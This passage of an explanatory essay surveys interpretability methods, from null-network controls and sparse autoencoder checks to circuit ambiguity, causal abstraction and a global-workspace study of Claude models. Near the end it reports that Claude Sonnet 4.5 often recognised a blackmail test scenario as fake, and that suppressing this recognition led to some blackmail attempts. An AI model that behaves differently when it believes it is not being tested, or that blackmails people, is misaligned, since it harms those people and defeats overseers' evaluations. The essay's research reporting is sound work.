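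A training experiment by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues adds some support. They trained only half the heads of a small mathematical model at a time, with five runs for each choice of heads. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, training the synergistic half worked better than training a random or redundant half. When the model learned from worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference. They interpret this as a link between synergy and generalisation, but the two kinds of training also differ in their data and feedback.

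Zhang and colleagues use stronger words for nearly the same measurements. They call the synergistic heads "abstract" and the redundant ones "memory", and describe the middle layers as the "physical entity" of abstract reasoning. Their "memory" heads are those whose strength overlaps with that of other heads over time, and they need not store anything. The work on factual recall links storage to MLP blocks in the middle layers, the same layers where Zhang and colleagues locate abstraction.

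They also report that ablating the abstract heads caused performance to crash by up to 400%. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, so this figure must describe something else, such as a rise in error. They compare the middle layers' high "energy consumption" to the brain's use of glucose, but their formula measures how much a layer changes the length and direction of the stream. The layers of an ordinary transformer all perform the same amount of arithmetic, so a layer with high "energy" uses no more electricity than its neighbours.

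Neither paper specifies what any head in the core computes. "Integrates information" would apply equally well to an adder, an induction head and a head that resolves pronouns, and it isn't enough to predict what any of them will output when an input changes.

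## Testing the tools on networks whose workings are known

After their microprocessor study, Jonas and Kording recommended first trying methods on systems that people already understand. Researchers have since done this with neural networks in two ways. Some run a method on a *null network*, which lacks the function in question (for example, because its weights are random), to see whether the method finds the function anyway. Others use a network so small or artificial that they already know the right answer.

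### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A common type of analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. This type of analysis tests many small volumes of the brain separately. At the usual threshold of $p$ < 0.05, one in 20 tests finds an effect where there is none, so 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false findings. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 1,000 tests would require $p$ < 0.00005.

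*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some summary measures of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at $p$ < 0.05. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations, also told positive from negative reviews better than chance. Someone who knew only these results might report that BERT has a sentiment region, even though this network had not been trained.

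Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, which were individually weak. It won't remove the probe's result, because a probe can succeed on a random network without relying on chance. Random layers still give different words different vectors, so the activations for "a dreadful film" differ from those for "a wonderful film". The probe is trained on labelled reviews, so it learns which differences go with bad ones. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but only because they contain information about the words.

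The remedy is to compare the trained network with null networks instead of with guessing. An experimenter runs the same method on $B$ random versions of the network and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random null networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

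*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test with 100 random versions. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random versions. The later layers came closest, so the trained model may well have learned something about sentiment that the test was too weak to confirm. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions. The other layers may still contain this information, since a layer that merely passes on a word like "the", which is always an article, also passes on its part of speech.

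The choice of null network determines what the comparison can show. To test whether a small Pythia model encodes the locations of places, the experimenters built null networks by randomising the model's layers but keeping its learned token vectors. A probe on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This figure fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. The last trained layers clearly outperformed the null networks, so they do add something. But if the experimenters had compared the probe's results only with guessing, they would have credited the layers with information that was mostly already in the token vectors.

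The search for "language units" needs the same kind of control, because its localizer selects the top 1% of units in any network, even a random one. Testing the selected units on new sentences helps, but a random network's units might also pass this test by responding consistently to the different tokens in sentences and non-words.

### Interpretable features without learning

Studies that use sparse autoencoders to split activations into features, each a direction in activation space, have a similar problem. Researchers often judge a feature by having a language model describe what it responds to, then testing whether the description correctly identifies text that activates the feature.

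In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. The descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random versions of the largest model as for the trained one, but the gap was wider for the smallest model. To check that the score could be low, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the score fell to nearly chance.

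A possible explanation for this control result is that a random network still gives the same token a consistent vector, so a feature can reliably respond to one particular word and be accurately described as "responds to the word 'kettle'". Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. In the random versions, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few. A good description score is therefore evidence of what a feature responds to, but another measurement is needed to tell whether the network learned anything more than the words.

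In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 entries and was the sum of, on average, 20 directions from a list of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in this data, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another type, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200. So sparse autoencoders can find the right directions, but a good reconstruction isn't evidence that they have.

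Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on using features to edit the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). However, one version could still learn a good deal. Its directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to their starting point stayed above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Within this limit, a direction that started perpendicular to a real feature could reach a similarity of about 0.6 to it.

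### One small network, thousands of explanations

Circuits also need testing on networks with a known answer, and in the smallest networks researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, the operation behind the adder's sum bit. They found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for logic gates that each neuron in a circuit could be computing, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

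They also worked in the other direction. They started from two ways to build XOR out of simpler gates, then intervened on neurons to find ones that behaved like each gate. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them.

Some of these numbers look worse than they are. In another of their XOR networks, a single circuit had 24 interpretations, and the published list shows how they arise. In half of them, one first-layer neuron, P, is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and another, Q, is 1 only if both inputs are 0. A neuron in the next layer, R, receives P and Q:

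| Inputs | P | Q | Activation of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | Between 0.777 and 0.987 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | Above 0.987 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | Below 0.777 |

If activations above 0.777 count as 1, R might be copying P or computing "P or Q". These explanations disagree only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which never happens. This is *underspecification*, where several explanations fit the evidence equally well because the cases that would distinguish them are missing.

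If only activations above 0.987 count as 1, R computes XOR and the output neuron copies it. With the lower threshold, the output neuron gets the answer by inverting a different neuron. These are two descriptions of the same activations, not two mechanisms. Reporting that R has three activation levels would avoid having to choose a threshold. The total of 45,543 is therefore far higher than the number of different things the network could be doing.

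The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss. One reason a network can have several working circuits is *overdetermination*, where more than one pathway is enough to produce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a network that copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does the one containing only B. Both are the same size, so a preference for the smallest circuit can't decide between them.

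An intervention can settle this case. If an experimenter feeds the network a 0 but sets A to 1, the output is 1, whereas the circuit without A predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit without B in the same way, so only the circuit with both neurons remains. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose a second pathway, and the backups behind self-repair may become active only after an ablation. The usual remedy for underspecification is instead to restrict the kinds of explanation one considers.

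When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, possibly because the network had less spare capacity for each one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Even some networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate had more than one explanation.

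None of these networks is a transformer, and language models are far too large for anyone to list all their circuits. Language models perform many tasks at once, which might reduce the ambiguity, but their size might increase it. For now, a researcher who finds one faithful circuit in a language model has good reason to call it "a circuit" for the task rather than "the circuit".

### Transformers compiled from programs

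Researchers can build transformers whose workings they know in advance. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know which attention heads and MLP blocks carry out each step. Because a compiler sets the weights, these transformers may differ from trained ones in ways that make them easier or harder to analyse. *InterpBench* (2024) narrows this gap with 85 transformers trained so that their heads and MLP blocks do the same jobs as those in a compiled model. It also includes a transformer trained to follow a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the task with Mary and John.

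Circuit-finding methods can succeed on networks whose circuits are already known. A 2023 paper by Conmy and colleagues, quoted by Méloux and colleagues, reports that an automatic method called ACDC "fully recovers the circuit" of a toy model. This is encouraging, since a method that failed on a toy model would deserve little trust on other networks. But finding the circuit recovers only part of the program. What each part computes can remain ambiguous, as the XOR circuit with 24 interpretations shows. Benchmarks of this kind also score methods against one intended circuit, so they are a poor guide to how the methods will behave on a network where several circuits work.

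### Matching any algorithm to any network

In many studies, researchers start from an algorithm and look for its variables in the network's activations. They use an interchange test, a form of activation patching that checks whether swapping a variable's value between two inputs has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. A variable need not correspond to a neuron, so they also search for a *mapping*, a reversible rule that converts the activations into new quantities. Most studies allow only linear mappings, in which each new quantity is a weighted sum of the activations.

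Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Every layer gives each input a different set of activations.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
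- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

A complicated enough mapping can produce this result by acting as a lookup table, if every input leaves its own distinct activations. It identifies the input from the activations, computes what the algorithm would output after the swap, and sets the activations to values that make the network give that answer. The mapping then computes the algorithm itself, and the network only provides activations that identify each input and a way to produce each output.

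In practice, even a network that can't do the task can match the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on the task with two names, using an algorithm with one variable that records whether the names come in the same order the second time. With a flexible mapping, models with random weights passed the interchange test 100% of the time. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained, so in this case the usual restriction to linear mappings did separate a trained network from a random one.

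The flexible mapping also failed when the test sentences used names that it had not met in its own training. It had learned how to handle particular names, which is what one would expect of a lookup table. (The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a search on limited data will find one that works on new inputs.)

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) bases its reply on this weakness. It accepts the theorem, and even that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the mapping gives an experimenter real control over the network. But it argues that a match explains a network only if it helps to predict what the network will do in new cases. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces, meaning that both pairs contain identical items or both contain different ones. If the child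 really compares the two relations, the same method should work for arrows.

To make such predictions, a mapping has to use quantities that the network itself uses, so the reply also favours limits on the allowed mappings. It doesn't set one limit for every network. Sutter and colleagues similarly recommend linear mappings where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information along directions. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

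The account of induction heads holds up well on new cases, and neither the tests on random tokens nor the evidence from the weights depends on a flexible mapping. A functional claim that rests only on an interchange test is much weaker, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

### A carry that the model doesn't use

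Restricting the search to linear mappings doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. They looked for a variable that records whether the last digits carry. The last digits carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so moving the variable's value from the second sum to the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Searches using plain rotations of the activations had failed to find such a variable in this model, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear mapping found one that often passed this test.

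A toy model shows how a variable can pass without being part of the computation. Suppose the activations include two numbers. The first, $d$, is 1 if the digits carry and −1 if they don't, but later layers ignore it. The second, $s$, is normally 0, and later layers add $10s$ to the answer. A linear mapping can replace these with $d + s$ and $d - s$. The experimenter then swaps only $d + s$:

| Sum | $d$ | $s$ | $d + s$ | $d - s$ | Answer |
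|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 29 |
| 27 + 64, with $d + s$ from 18 + 11 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 81 |

The answer falls by 10, as it would if $d + s$ were the carry. But the model never used $d$. The swap turned a difference in $d$ into a change in $s$, creating a connection that doesn't exist when the model runs normally. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*.

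They found the same arrangement in Llama. Within the two dimensions that the mapping picked out, one direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, and a perpendicular direction shifted the answer. Removing both dimensions only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs. The small extra drop might mean that the dimensions contribute a little, and self-repair could be masking a larger contribution. But Sutter and colleagues could also link the same carry information to changes other than 10, which makes no sense for a carry. In a smaller model, they made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, which is not a rule in English.

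The functional claim "these dimensions hold the carry, and the model uses it to set the tens digit" passed the test researchers commonly use for such claims. But it was precise enough to fail others, because it implies that removing those dimensions should impair addition and that the carry should be worth exactly 10. The second of these tests would not have applied to the label "carrying centre".

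## What organ words add to the evidence

When part of a network is named like an organ, as in "carrying centre", readers may assume it has the properties they associate with organs. A liver, for example, has an outline a surgeon can follow, is present in every healthy person, and can fail.

### Six implications

Organ words suggest at least six things that response, necessity and selectivity claims leave open. For each, some of the evidence is favourable and some isn't:

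| Implication | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The part had a boundary before anyone analysed the network | Two kinds of measurement found sharp changes at layers 6 and 25 of Qwen3-8B | A localizer selects the top 1% of units in any network, even a random one |
| It has one job | Copy suppression covers much of what head 10.7 of GPT-2 small does on ordinary text | A transistor in the 6502 serves whatever program is running |
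| No other part does that job | Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games | Llama and Qwen models could usually recall a fact by a second route through the layers |
| It has a purpose, so it can malfunction | DeepSeek built Engram to hold memorised material | Head 10.7 seemed to spoil predictions in the name task when it was working normally |
| Every individual has it | All eight small models in one study had strong induction heads | Removing "multiple demand" units had the expected effect in only three of ten models |
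| It resembles the human part | "Language units" respond to sentences and non-words much as the human language network does | Damaged models showed a largely different mix of symptoms from patients with aphasia |

Calling a component an organ implies several things about it, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Many transistors in the 6502 microprocessor are irreplaceable, but none has a job of its own in the sense that "Donkey Kong transistor" suggests. Induction heads occur in many models, but a single one is often dispensable. Real organs don't always have all the implied properties either, since the liver has many jobs and most people can live with one kidney.

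The implication about purpose is the hardest to test. Recordings and ablations can show what a part does, but a malfunction is a failure to do what the part is supposed to do. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about what gives a part its purpose.

### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. There are two main accounts of why only the pumping is its function.

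On the *selected-effects* account, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part exists. Larry Wright gave an early version in 1973, and Millikan developed the idea of a "proper function" in her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and have offspring, which spread the genes for building hearts. Hearts also thump, but that isn't their function because the thumping didn't help our ancestors survive or reproduce.

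On this account, a trait's past effects explain why it exists today. Garson raises a puzzle about this with zebras, whose stripes seem to deter biting flies. The explanation can sound circular, since stripes have to exist before they can deter flies, but zebras have stripes today because the stripes of *earlier* zebras deterred flies. The account also makes sense of malfunction. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

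Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that naming a part's function explains how a larger system does something, not why the part is there. On his *causal-role* account, a part has the function of doing $\phi$, relative to an analysis of how the system does $\psi$, if the part can do $\phi$ and the analysis explains $\psi$ partly by that ability. The standard analysis of circulation includes the heart's pumping but not its noise. The noise does have a function relative to another capacity, such as the body's ability to reveal a leaking valve to a doctor with a stethoscope. A part can therefore have as many functions as there are capacities worth explaining.

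Cummins also argues against defining a function as something the system needs. The function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, yet he doesn't need it as long as the right one works. He adds that if scientists had at first known only about left kidneys, that definition would have made everything they said about the organ's function false. By the same reasoning, an attention head can have a function even if the network has a backup for it.

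The two accounts give different answers about another of his examples. A stone falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic, and for centuries local people use its shadow to tell the time. The stone works as the pointer of a sundial, but that isn't why it is there.

So far, a functional claim about a network has meant a claim about causal role. The word "organ" also suggests a selected effect, and whether a network can have selected effects depends on how one thinks about training.

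### Does training count as selection?

The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes selected effects as depending on evolution "or some other form of selection". Training is an obvious candidate. In its simplest form, each step changes a weight $w$ by the rule

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Weights move in whichever direction lowers the loss, so a component's effect on the loss helps to explain why the component is there. Induction heads are a plausible example, since they lower the loss on repeated text.

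There are two good reasons to doubt that Millikan's account of proper functions applies to trained networks. Proper functions depend on reproduction, in which an item exists because its ancestors had similar traits that made a difference, but an ordinary training run has one network and no ancestors. The training rule also adjusts weights based on what a small change *would* do, whereas natural selection works on variants that have already lived or died. For example, a weight of 0 contributes nothing, but training can still push it to 0.1 before it has ever been useful.

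The second difference matters less as training goes on. Once the weight is 0.1, it affects the loss, and later steps will shrink it if it increases the loss. So whether the weight persists depends partly on its effects, even though its first appearance didn't. It seems fair to count training as selection in a broad sense that doesn't require reproduction. The small network that plays Space Invaders may meet even the stricter standard, because Fakhar and Hilgetag produced it with an evolutionary algorithm.

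Even in the broad sense, training doesn't select for everything a component does. Biologists call a by-product of other traits a "spandrel", and Millikan treats biologically useful spandrels as having causal-role functions. Self-repair in language models may be a spandrel. Layer normalisation partly compensates for an ablated head, which gives the compensation a causal role in the damaged model. But if the model was trained without dropout, no head was ever missing during training, so training can't have selected any part of the model for compensating.

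Researchers can know one kind of function without the other. They have a fairly good account of head 10.7's causal role, but they don't know why training produced it. Snapshots saved during training could help, because researchers can use them to measure how a component affected the loss while it was forming. Biologists can seldom make a comparable measurement for an organ.

### Reverse inference

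Organ words also affect how people interpret new observations. Suppose a volunteer listens to music in a brain scanner, a region associated with language becomes active, and a researcher concludes that the volunteer is processing the music as language. Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is called *reverse inference*. Russell Poldrack's 2006 critique of this practice is a standard reference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites it for the central difficulty that a neural system isn't uniquely associated with one cognitive function.

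Bayes' theorem shows how much the activity is worth as evidence:

$$P(\text{process} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process})\,P(\text{process})}{P(\text{active})}.$$

Suppose half of all tasks involve language, and the region is active in 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Seeing it active raises the probability of language processing only from 50% to 67%. If the region were active in just 5% of the other tasks, the probability would be 94%. The inference therefore depends mostly on how often the region is active when the process is absent.

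A localizer tests for false alarms against only one alternative. Suppose a model's "theory of mind units" become active as it reads a contract. The localizer compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, which doesn't rule out that the units simply respond to mentions of people, who also appear in contracts. The units' name makes it natural to conclude that the model is working out what each party believes, and fewer readers would conclude this if the name were neutral, such as "set A". Researchers who study language models can measure the false alarms directly by running thousands of prompts that have nothing to do with beliefs.

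### In defence of analogies

Biologists have often named parts before understanding them. "Cortex" is Latin for bark, "hippocampus" comes from the Greek for seahorse, and "amygdala" from the Greek for almond. These names did little harm because they describe only how a part looks. The closest equivalent in a network is a name like "head 10.7", which gives a location. A name like "reasoning cortex" is riskier because it also implies a function.

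Neuroscience can also offer more than names. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) draws on the idea, which goes back to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio in 1976, that one can explain an intelligent system at several *levels of explanation*. Induction heads illustrate three common ones:

- The *computational* level gives the problem to be solved, which is to predict the next token in a sequence that has occurred before.
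- The *algorithmic* level gives the steps: find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.
- The *implementation* level gives the parts that carry out the steps, a previous-token head and an induction head.

The framework separates kinds of explanation from *levels of organization*, such as a single cell or a whole region, so choosing to study layers instead of neurons doesn't settle which kind of explanation will result. The word "organ" indicates a large part, but not the problem it solves or the steps it uses. The framework also includes a warning that "filler terms" sometimes mask gaps in an explanation, and a phrase like "reasoning cortex" can easily become one.

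The best defence of analogies is that they suggest experiments. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the comparison with the human language network to choose units and to decide what response profile to look for. Westerhoff and colleagues compared a router to the thalamus, which led to a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Most organ analogies don't lead to a testable prediction at all. The AI company Anthropic made a much more ambitious attempt in July 2026.

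### Turning "workspace" into tests

According to *global workspace theory*, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processors. We can then talk about this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed five properties that a workspace should have and tested each one, rather than relying on the resemblance alone. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

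Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, looks for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular token, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ affects $h_{\text{final},t'}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns vectors into logits gives one direction per token. The *J-space* consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

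The researchers could then swap one concept for another. If the stream contains 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant", the swap gives it 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider", and changes nothing else.

| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Have the model think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | The model names rugby |
| Control on request | Tell the model to work out 3² − 2 while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in the lens, but not in the output |
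| Internal reasoning | Ask for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Flexible use | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about its capital, language and continent | All three answers change to match China |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | The model says the passage is in French, but continues it in Spanish |

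The swap works less reliably on average than the examples suggest. On 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, it produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in a smaller model. In the test of flexible use, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

The first property is partly true by construction, since the lens selects directions that affect what the model says, so the other four are stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the same concepts worked as well outside the J-space. They represented each unstated intermediate by its average activations, without using the lens, and split this representation into parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed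 the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the part outside changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

The "spider" direction might also have worked because it already contained some of the answer, "8". If so, swapping "spider" and swapping "8" should take effect at the same depth, but in Sonnet 4.5, swaps like the "spider" one took effect earlier than swaps of the answer. In one of the commentaries Anthropic invited, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports reproducing the core findings in an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. But on some of his prompts the two kinds of swap worked about equally well, so the distinction may be less clear in that model.

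Selectivity is harder to assess. Removing the strongest J-space directions lowered accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice exam questions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the spared tasks as "automatic". They acknowledge that it isn't always obvious which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't. That would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition. Researchers can test the claim only if they classify the tasks beforehand, as they could with continuing a passage and naming its language.

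### Where the comparison stops

Gurnee and colleagues also tested for structural features of a workspace. J-space content appeared between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. About 25 directions were active at once, and they never explained more than 10% of the variation in the stream beyond what random directions did. MLP blocks amplified these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small set of attention heads copied them between positions. With those heads ablated, the model reported an artificially inserted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%.

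Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory, pointed out in their commentary that information should enter the workspace abruptly, an effect they call *ignition*. Gurnee and colleagues then tested this by giving the model blends of two countries' token vectors in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers the activations varied smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% depth they settled near those for one country or the other. This measurement didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth.

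Other parts of the theory don't carry over. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate specialised processors or the recurrent loops that sustain a workspace in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache add that the J-space has no neurons of its own, because its directions are spread across the same units that carry everything else. It therefore lacks the physical boundary that "organ" suggests. Gurnee and colleagues do use some organ words more loosely, calling the layers before and after the band "sensory" and "motor". They admit that they drew the line between "workspace" and "motor" partly after seeing the results.

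In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they find strong support for it. The next is that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what happens to it. They consider the evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive, partly because we should expect a method that looks for directions with large effects on later output to find influential ones. The strongest claim is that the stream connects separate modules, as global workspace theory describes. Nanda accepts that the model has a kind of working memory for intermediate results but has no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. The main finding doesn't depend on the workspace analogy, although the analogy helped produce it.

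The lens also makes reverse inference tempting because its output consists of words. When Sonnet 4.5 read a test scenario that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. A reader could easily conclude that the model knew it was being tested, and Gurnee and colleagues checked this by removing the directions for these and related words. The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

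The researchers couldn't confirm another reading in the same way. When they told a model not to think about something, "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the model had been trained as an assistant. They tentatively interpret this as the model noticing its own failure, but acknowledge that the instruction alone might have produced the word. Comparing failures with successes would help distinguish these explanations, but the model almost never succeeded with these prompts.

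## What a functional claim has to specify

"These neurons do addition" is better than "arithmetic centre", but it leaves open, for example, whether the neurons can add any two numbers or only single digits, and whether they perform the whole calculation or just one step. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to specify seven things, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

### Seven requirements

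A functional claim has to name the component and give the rule that sets its boundary. Without a good rule, the component may include parts that contribute almost nothing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they reproduced the model, so both boundaries were probably too wide.

A functional claim also has to name *the component's inputs and outputs*. This helps distinguish a component that computes a result from one that only passes it on. For example, if a group of neurons adds two numbers, the sum shouldn't already be present in an earlier layer.

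*The mapping* must give the output for each input at the right level of detail. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If we were told that the bird pecks because the target is crimson, we would wrongly expect it to ignore scarlet. Similarly, calling head 10.7 of GPT-2 small a "negative name mover" would lead us to wrongly expect it to have no effect on words that aren't names, such as "love".

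*The range of inputs* matters because different mappings can agree on part of it. If every test sum is below 10, a component that outputs the whole sum behaves the same as one that outputs only its last digit. They differ on 7 + 5, where the first outputs 12 and the second outputs 2.

On the causal-role account, a part has a function only relative to some capacity of the whole network, so a functional claim has to specify which one. Otherwise, two sound results can seem to contradict each other. For example, induction heads matter a great deal for one of the two abilities called "in-context learning" and much less for the other.

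A component can also contain information that the rest of the network ignores, so a functional claim needs *evidence that later parts use the output*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the answer. Ablation can test whether the network uses the information, but not how.

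Finally, researchers need to compare a claim with *rival descriptions and null networks*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also asks them to report every explanation that survives the comparison. If they compared only a short list of candidates, readers should treat that list as an assumption. Exploratory work is exempt because its purpose is to produce hypotheses.

### Causal abstraction

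The most developed formal version of these requirements is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change in the network. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues sets out a method with three stages:

1. Write down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour.
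2. Match each variable in the algorithm to a place in the network.
3. Swap activations between inputs to check the match.

The second stage produces an *alignment*. The alignment divides the network's activations into separate groups, one for each variable in the algorithm, and leaves out any that correspond to no variable. It also gives a rule for translating each group's activations into a value of its variable.

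The swap in the third stage is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm has to predict the new answer. The network runs on the *base* input, and the swapped-in activations come from the *source* input.

The 2021 paper illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, $a + b + c$. The hypothesis is that the network first adds $a$ and $b$, and that a certain component carries the result. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The test reruns the network on this input but replaces the component's activation with its activation from an input where $a = 4$ and $b = 5$. If the component carries $a + b$, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If instead it carries only $a$, and $b$ reaches the output by another route, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

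Not every swap is this informative. These are the answers that four different accounts predict for four source inputs:

| Source input | Component carries $a + b$ | Carries only $a$ | Carries $a + b + c$ | Network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| (4, 2, 6) | 9 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 3) | 12 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| (2, 1, 6) | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Only with (4, 5, 6) does each of the four accounts predict a different answer. With (4, 2, 6), $a + b$ and $a$ alone both predict 9, because $b$ is 2 in both inputs. With (4, 5, 3), the prediction is the same whether the component carries $a + b$ or the finished answer. With (2, 1, 6), an answer of 6 would fit both the hypothesis and a component that does nothing.

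### The accuracy score

Researchers usually try many swaps and report the share in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. This is the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

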